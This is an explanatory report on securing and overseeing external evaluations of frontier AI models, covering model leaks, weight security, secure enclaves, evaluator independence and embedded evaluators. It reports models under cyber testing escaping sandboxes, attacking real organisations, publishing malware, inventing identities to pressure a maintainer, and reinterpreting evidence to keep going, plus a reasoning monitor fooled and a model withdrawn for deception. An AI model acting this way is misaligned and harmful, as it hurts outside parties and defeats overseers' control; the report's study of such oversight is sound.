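In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model. The complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, which fits Meta's role, though whoever uploaded the file presumably did so deliberately. They describe the researchers' purpose as safety and security work, but Meta released the model for research, and the recipients were not evaluators checking a model it intended to keep closed.

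LLaMA was far weaker than current models, but its leak is still the clearest example of why reading internals rates high for both theft and accidental exposure. Meta had approved the recipients, but that didn't help once so many people had copies of the file, and Meta had no way to recover the copies.

The breach of Claude Mythos Preview was much more closely tied to evaluation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model since Anthropic announced it two weeks earlier. One of them had a login for their work at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic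 had used for other models, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. According to an extract that Slashdot posted under the same title, the group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment. A week later CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, said that three people had gained access and that Anthropic had revoked it.

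The contractor was an evaluator only in a loose sense. No public account shows that it was an independent body checking Anthropic's safety claims, and its "evaluating" may have been routine work such as scoring answers. A login for some models also seems to have been enough to open others. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributed the breach to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of its vendor.

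This was misuse of a login to query a model, which the matrix rates medium. That seems about right, since there is no sign that anyone copied the weights and Anthropic could end the access. The two weeks of use before the story broke are more worrying, because a group that wanted to attack something could have done a lot in that time. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*) that China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from the forum's success and gave no other evidence.

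The largest alleged leak did not depend on evaluators' access to models. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, over millions of requests. They allegedly used ordinary APIs, cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies that disguised where requests came from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms. China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

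The agencies write that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. The general accusation doesn't depend on those entries, but they are a reason not to rely on the list to match DeepSeek's models to their sources.

An evaluator would add very little to traffic on this scale. Trajectory Labs sent about 6,500 requests in its attack on Fable 5.1, while the agencies count requests in the millions. But an evaluator's outputs may be worth more per request. The agencies list extracting chains of thought among the companies' tactics, and evaluators sometimes get the raw chain of thought, or a helpful-only version of the model, when customers don't. And since Mythos isn't on general sale, the only outputs anyone could copy are those held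 by testers and approved users. The medium rating for theft by querying suits a restricted model like Mythos but looks too high for a model that anyone can buy.

None of these leaks began with someone altering a closed model's internals, the kind of access that Hurel and colleagues rate as most dangerous. This is only weak evidence against their ratings, because developers have given outsiders so little of that access.

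### How long a leak matters

A thief gains much less from stealing a model once another developer has published the weights of an equally capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match closed models at hacking. AISI gave both kinds of model the same tests and checked which earlier closed model each open-weight model had caught up with.

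On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. In the 32-step practice network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives the network comparison less weight because it has fewer practice networks than short tasks. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the midpoint of the range of lags has fallen by about a third, from eight months to five and a half.

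Lyptus Research made a similar estimate, putting the lag on offensive cyber tasks at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at writing exploits. The Decoder judged that this fitted AISI's range, though NIST, CAISI's parent agency, calls the evaluations preliminary.

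AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. It also warns that its figures don't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

If the lag is *L* months and a model leaks *t* months after release, the thief's head start is roughly *L* − *t* months. With a six-month lag, a leak on launch day gives an attacker a six-month head start, and a leak five months later gives one month. The lag also limits what a restriction can achieve. If a developer takes three months to vet the organisations it wants to help, half of a six-month lead is gone before they start work.

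Still, defenders can do a lot in a few months. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by 21 April Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Those patches will keep working after attackers get an equally good model, if people install them. The developer can also restrict its next model in the same way, which keeps approved defenders some months ahead even though no single restriction lasts long.

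The months are valuable partly because the open-weight models that come after them rarely refuse dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Price won't stop many attackers either. A full-length run on AISI's practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

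Restrictions may also lengthen the lag. If Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, as the US agencies allege, withholding some outputs should slow them down. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable passes flagged cyber requests to a weaker model, so its answers would have taught K3 relatively little about hacking. This could be how distillation led to K3's weakness at exploits, a link The Decoder suggests is possible. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued more broadly that companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in their models as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

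Some leaked information stays useful for longer than the lag. A rival that learns how a developer trained its model can use the method on its own next model and later ones. AISI's estimate doesn't cover dangerous biological capabilities. A few months is enough time to patch a browser but rarely enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, so a restriction on these capabilities would have to last longer to do as much good.

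The lag is also a reason for developers to give evaluators more access to older models. Once open-weight models have caught up with a closed model, letting evaluators read its internals adds little to what attackers can already do, although a leak could still reveal design secrets. Evaluators could develop and practise white-box methods on these older models, and would then need less time with the newest one.

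## Securing and containing a model under investigation

Once a developer has decided what a tester may do with a model, it has to make sure that nobody can do more. Hurel and colleagues sort the safeguards for this into three kinds. Technical controls work through hardware and software, procedural controls are routines that people follow, and contractual controls are promises that one side can hold the other to. In the order in which a developer and an evaluator would apply them, the main ones are:

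| Stage | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Hardware login keys; an interface limited to the agreed test | Screening of staff; security training; need-to-know approval | Assessment of the evaluator's own security; intellectual property terms |
| During access | Least privilege; no-export environments; secure enclaves | Logging and review of sessions; checks for unusual activity | Ban on collecting outputs for distillation; duty to report breaches and dangerous capabilities |
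| After access | Logins that expire automatically | Termination checklists; coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks | Destruction of data; search for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for all the technical controls and for two procedural ones, need-to-know approval and the review of query patterns. The developer and the evaluator share the rest. It is odd that the evaluator has sole responsibility for none of the controls, because only the evaluator can control how its staff store transcripts on their own machines. Sharing a duty also makes it easy for each side to assume the other has done the work, and a misunderstanding of that kind led to several of the incidents described below.

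The list has no entry for model manipulation. But Hurel and colleagues recommend sandboxed fine-tuning (fine-tuning in an isolated environment) as a precaution against jailbreaks, and this would also deal with most of the manipulation risk.

Checking the evaluator's security is probably the most useful step before access begins. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes 12 ways a remote test could go wrong and ranks each by how capable the attacker would have to be. Seven require only a hobbyist or an opportunistic professional. In one, an evaluator accidentally posts a login key publicly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each problem happens, but the breach of Mythos Preview through a contractor's login was of this simple kind.

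During the test, least privilege means that each account can open only what its user needs. That rule should have kept the contractor's login away from Anthropic's other unreleased models. A developer can also overlook a whole group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. A no-export environment also stops testers from copying out the sensitive files they work with.

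Cancelling a login after the test is easy, but destroying the data is harder to get right because somebody may need it later. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test the previous January. It found out only because the transcripts still existed. It would be better for the evaluator to delete its copies while the developer, or a third party that neither side controls, keeps one sealed set.

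Contracts can protect the evaluator too. Hurel and colleagues recommend safe harbour terms, which shield researchers from legal action over work done in good faith. Tlaie and Farrell support confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, but warn that the agreements must not weaken whistleblower protections.

### Four places to run a test

Who can see what also depends on where the model runs.

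| Place | Who holds the weights | Who can see the tests | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Developer or its cloud provider | Evaluator and developer | Outputs, logins and the evaluator's questions |
| Secure enclave | Developer, with a readable copy only inside the enclave | Evaluator only, if both sides set it up that way | The approved results; any flaws in the hardware |
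| Locked room at the developer | Developer | Evaluator, and usually the developer, which owns the machines | Whatever testers remember or smuggle out; the evaluator's questions |
| Evaluator's or government's machines | Evaluator as well as developer | Evaluator only | The weights themselves |

Outside testers mostly use a remote interface, which keeps the weights with the developer but lets the developer read every question. Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic on its Mythos-class models presumably includes evaluators' tests. A developer could train its next model on the questions, perhaps by accident, and the model would then score better without being any safer. A government's questions about weapons may themselves be secret.

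Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site tests because the evaluator gets deep access while the developer keeps full control of the weights. But they call such tests "currently unfeasible", since governments may see foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These objections apply to foreign inspectors, whereas an American evaluator can visit an American developer without a treaty. Tlaie and Farrell also recommend voluntary visits in the meantime. The everyday difficulty is getting the evaluator's tools to work on the developer's machines, which could take up most of a three-day test.

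Handing over a copy of the weights gives the evaluator the most freedom but protects the developer least. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for protecting weights, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker, from hobbyists at SL1 to the best-resourced state operations at SL5. Tlaie and Farrell used the five classes of attacker to rank their 12 scenarios. Anthropic cited RAND when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026. According to the passage, as quoted by Blockchain News, SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

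According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company-wide security effort that began in April cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

A second copy of the weights at another site can only add to the risk, because the developer keeps its own. If each site had an independent 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A security agency's classified network may be safer than the developer's, while a small non-profit's is probably much less safe. Few tests justify a second copy when an enclave or a locked room could provide the same access. A second copy is easiest to justify when a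 government has secret tests that it can't take outside its own network.

### Studying a model without copying it

A secure enclave, which engineers also call a trusted execution environment, keeps a program and its data encrypted in a computer's memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read them. This can give both sides privacy, with the weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the developer. A test would go roughly like this:

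1. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions. Each keeps its own key.
2. The enclave loads a program that both sides have read and approved. The chip computes a fingerprint of that program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they match the approved program, each sends its key directly to the enclave.
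4. Inside the enclave, the program unlocks the weights and the questions and runs the model. The evaluator's tools read the activations as the model works.
5. A filter releases only the kinds of result that both sides agreed on, such as a probe's score for each question. The enclave then erases everything else.

The weights can have a fingerprint too. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking it before a remote test so that the developer can't submit a less dangerous model in place of the real one. After launch, a matching fingerprint would also show that the developer was selling the model it had submitted. However, any further training, even if harmless, changes the fingerprint.

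The most complete design of this sort is *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It combines secure hardware with a standard interface that gives evaluators measurements of a model's internal workings but never its raw weights. A third component controls what leaves the secure hardware, to limit how much anyone could extract. Nuclear inspectors use devices called information barriers for a similar purpose.

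A limit on outputs makes it slow to smuggle out a model's weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the filter releases at most 100 megabytes a day, an evaluator who managed to disguise pieces of the weights as results would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to copy them all. The limit would not stop someone from taking out a jailbreak, which fits in a few kilobytes. The filter therefore also has to restrict the kind of information that gets out, and somebody has to write those rules separately for each type of test.

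The ICML proposal describes the secure hardware as ready for production, but the interface for evaluators is a design that nobody has yet built and tested. The proposal calls for a pilot facility. This is still an advance on 2025, when Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising option but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust a chip, but they judged it far from ready for modern language models.

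Having to trust the hardware remains a weakness. Tlaie and Farrell describe side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from a computer's power use or timing, though they expect only the most capable attackers to be able to carry one out.

Hiding the questions also prevents the developer from checking the logs for signs of distillation or a stolen login. The obvious solution is to run the monitoring inside the enclave, with software that both sides have inspected and that raises an alarm without revealing the questions, though this would also have to be built.

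Enclaves are best suited to tests in which the model answers questions and the evaluator measures what happens inside it. In a cyber test, the model acts as an agent, running commands on other machines for hours. An enclave can protect the weights during such a test, but it does not contain the agent's actions.

### Tests that reached the real world

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated cyber test by exploiting an unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of them by then, and neither had noticed. It later found a case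 from January, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Unlike OpenAI's models, these models didn't have to break out, because a misconfiguration had left their internet connection open. Their prompts said they had no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, the testing company that built all four exercises and later assessed GPT-6 Astra. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, but they attacked real systems while trying to do so. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The seven runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so anyone monitoring them live would have had plenty of time to stop them.

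Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in its September review. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence. When they made a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might do real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

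The internal research model stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic restarted it, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the first stop may have been chance.

AISI's case is more awkward for evaluators, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise by seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox.

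Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but the runs weren't independent because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Evaluators who run many copies at once should check what each copy could leave behind for the others.

The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring specifically for the exercise. It had also worded some prompts wrongly, which led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

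Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions, which it set out in August. The conditions apply to every organisation that tests such a model with reduced cyber safeguards. The test environment should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model's interface. Before any runs, evaluators should confirm that the task can be solved and have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision. During each run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes beyond the permitted limits.

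Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim can give the model reason to think that anything it finds must be simulated. There is some evidence that instructions work. In AISI's later experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit ban on internet access almost eliminated malicious actions outside the exercise, although the internet in that experiment was also simulated.

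The monitor needs to check more than the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran a new chain-of-thought monitor on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. That is encouraging, but Anthropic developed them after seeing these incidents, and they may miss a different kind.

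Some of these precautions make tests less informative. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and a model without it may look weaker than it is. If evaluators tell a model exactly where the limits are, they can't learn whether it would have respected them unprompted. Evaluators could measure what a model can do in a closed network with explicit limits, and study what it tends to do in a separate, fully simulated setting. The model may recognise the simulation, but that seems better than experimenting on people outside the test.

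Anthropic can reasonably set such conditions, but they also let a developer turn away evaluators that can't afford to meet them. They also oblige the developer to let evaluators see the model's reasoning, because evaluators can't monitor it otherwise. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice the open connection, so every test agreement should name one person who must check the connection before the first run.

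### Keeping or deleting a withdrawn model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception in the model. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

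Cancelling a launch leaves open what happens to the weights and whether the developer's staff may keep using the model. An unreleased model can still do damage. OpenAI tightened its sandboxing, network access and permissions in August after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Earlier that month, before releasing the original Astra, it had paused the parts of its internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

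The case for keeping a withdrawn model is that researchers can learn from it. A model that its developer has caught deceiving people is good for testing whether lie detectors and probes work. Comparing it with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, might show whether OpenAI removed the deception or only made it harder to detect. Investigators may also need the model again after an incident. Anthropic could rerun its models from the middle of a transcript only because it still had their weights. Without those experiments, it would probably have kept its first, more comfortable explanation.

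The main argument for deletion is that someone could steal the model, but OpenAI has to protect GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, and a thief who could steal either model would gain little from the older one. Even after deletion, the developer could make a similar model again, because it would still have the training data, the code and probably earlier snapshots. Governments have argued for decades over a comparable choice, whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus.

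The developer is the simplest custodian, since nobody has to move the weights. But its staff might be tempted to use a capable, idle model, and outsiders would have to take the developer's word that nobody was using it. One solution would be to encrypt the only remaining copy and split the key between the developer and a safety institute, so that neither could run the model alone. Outside researchers could then apply to study it through an enclave or in a locked room on the developer's premises.

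There is already a partial precedent for outside study. One of the models in Anthropic's July report was an internal research model that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR could query the models involved. By September, Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

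A custodian should also set a date for reconsidering whether to keep the model. The risk of theft is greatest in the first months, when the model is also most useful for checking its successor. Once open-weight models have caught up with it, the risk of theft is no longer much of a reason to delete it, unless it has dangerous biological capabilities that they still lack.

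## Choosing private evaluators and setting their terms

Developers currently usually choose who tests their models, and even a well-secured test depends on those people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in testing frontier models and independence from the company among an evaluator's necessary qualities. An evaluator seeking access to a restricted model should also be able to keep secrets and take responsibility for how its staff use that access.

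### What an applicant should have to show

Skill in evaluating one risk doesn't carry over to another. METR has a good record of testing how AI agents are monitored. According to its list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with someone from Redwood Research, revealed more. That record is little evidence of whether METR could judge a bioweapons risk. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

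A developer or an accrediting body could check applicants' competence directly by giving them an older model with a planted fault, such as a backdoor, and seeing who finds it. A team might still pass only because it was good at finding the kind of fault the examiners had thought to plant. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team can rerun a repeatable test and catch the first team's mistakes.

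Security is easier to inspect, since a developer can hire someone to attack the applicant's systems. METR (2026) reported two real attacks on its own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and invested more in security. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by codename, according to its account of its six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). An applicant that reports no incidents isn't necessarily safer than METR, because it may have failed to notice attacks.

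Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. If a developer selects and pays an evaluator and can decide not to rehire it, the evaluator risks losing business by publishing unfavorable findings. The developer can create this pressure without threatening anyone, simply by continuing to hire the evaluators it finds easiest to work with.

METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment this autumn, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

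Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture is more worrying. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic, but Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, might find it harder. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

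An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still have other ties to them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

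METR's record is some evidence against this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But a friendly evaluator might often publish moderate criticism and hold back only when the stakes were highest.

Developers usually hold evaluators accountable for misuse through a contract that names the staff with access, requires logged sessions and sets penalties. But a small non-profit couldn't pay for the damage if an employee leaked a jailbreak for a model like Mythos, so the effective penalty is loss of access. The developer could also revoke access merely because an evaluator had embarrassed it. It would be better for an outside body to decide when an evaluator has forfeited its access, though the developer could still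 suspend a login in an emergency.

### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body of this kind, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body, also a non-profit, would hold AI auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

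The rest of the proposal also draws on financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues do not settle who should pay for audits, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

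They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it guards and uses models that it hasn't released. To tell readers how much an audit is worth, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The peak of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
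| AAL-2 | Risks at the level of the company, from more non-public information and with less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

The levels clarify how to read a favourable result. At AAL-1, "the risk is low" means roughly that the risk is low if the company's account is accurate. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire when one of them no longer holds. At the current pace of releases, that could happen within weeks.

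Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour), which would all gain work if developers adopted the scheme. The precedent is also only partly reassuring. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accountants Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's false accounts. Its oversight makes it riskier for auditors to please a client, but they still have a reason to do so because listed companies pay their own auditors.

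### What the EU expects

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has rules on outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, they commit to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test each model. An evaluator qualifies if it knows the risk being tested, has experience testing models and proper information security, and agrees to protect commercial secrets.

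The code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

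A model that sets a new record at hacking shouldn't fall under the exception for similarly safe models. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse, because the developer judges who is qualified. A developer that required evaluators to have the security of an intelligence agency could run an honest search and find no one.

Signatories must also give evaluators enough access, information and time, but how much is enough is disputed. The code lists activations, gradients, chains of thought and model versions with minimal safeguards as things an evaluator may need, but lets the developer weigh them against the security of the model. When Apollo Research asks for activations and a developer refuses, both can therefore cite the same passage. Charnock and colleagues defined access levels to try to settle the dispute. A clear number might not be enough, though, since most known tests have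 been much shorter than the code's 20 working days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, evaluators and developers have been trying a different arrangement, in which outsiders work on the developer's premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company that month to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

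Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI signed four narrower agreements in November, each covering a different subject. The table compares Anthropic's with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

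| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected tests and transcripts |
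| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which turned the offer down. He welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

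Apollo's pilot is nonetheless a large improvement on its earlier access. It involves six people for four months, whereas OpenAI had given Apollo three days to test GPT-6 Astra. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. It also lets the company keep an awkward remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then disclose the refusal.

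Transluce accepted tighter conditions. OpenAI approves each member of its team and can refuse its requests for more access, though Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce also may not publish results about internal models, which is the most serious restriction in any of the known terms. OpenAI withdrew one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before it went on sale, after finding high levels of deception. If an evaluator working under Transluce's terms found a similar problem in another unreleased model, it could not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still learn of the finding, because it is due to receive the full report. OpenAI can also ask all four organisations to delay publication.

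Anthropic compared its METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. This is one reason for the proposals to place government staff in AI companies.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. Only Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be continuous. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but both are part of the organisation being assessed.

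Evaluators also disagree about what they should do once they are inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to test this way. She would have evaluators work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing the evidence. Apollo's method gives a clearer answer when the claim is precise, such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". But the developer chooses which claims to make, and it may make none about the most important risk.

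### What the private evidence changed

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn from non-public material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without employee-like access. The review took place under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, though the company made no redactions.

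METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR had much less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same verdict for a worse reason. The reason matters because each new model is more capable than the last, which weakens the argument METR found most convincing. METR learned this by reading one document, without access to any model.

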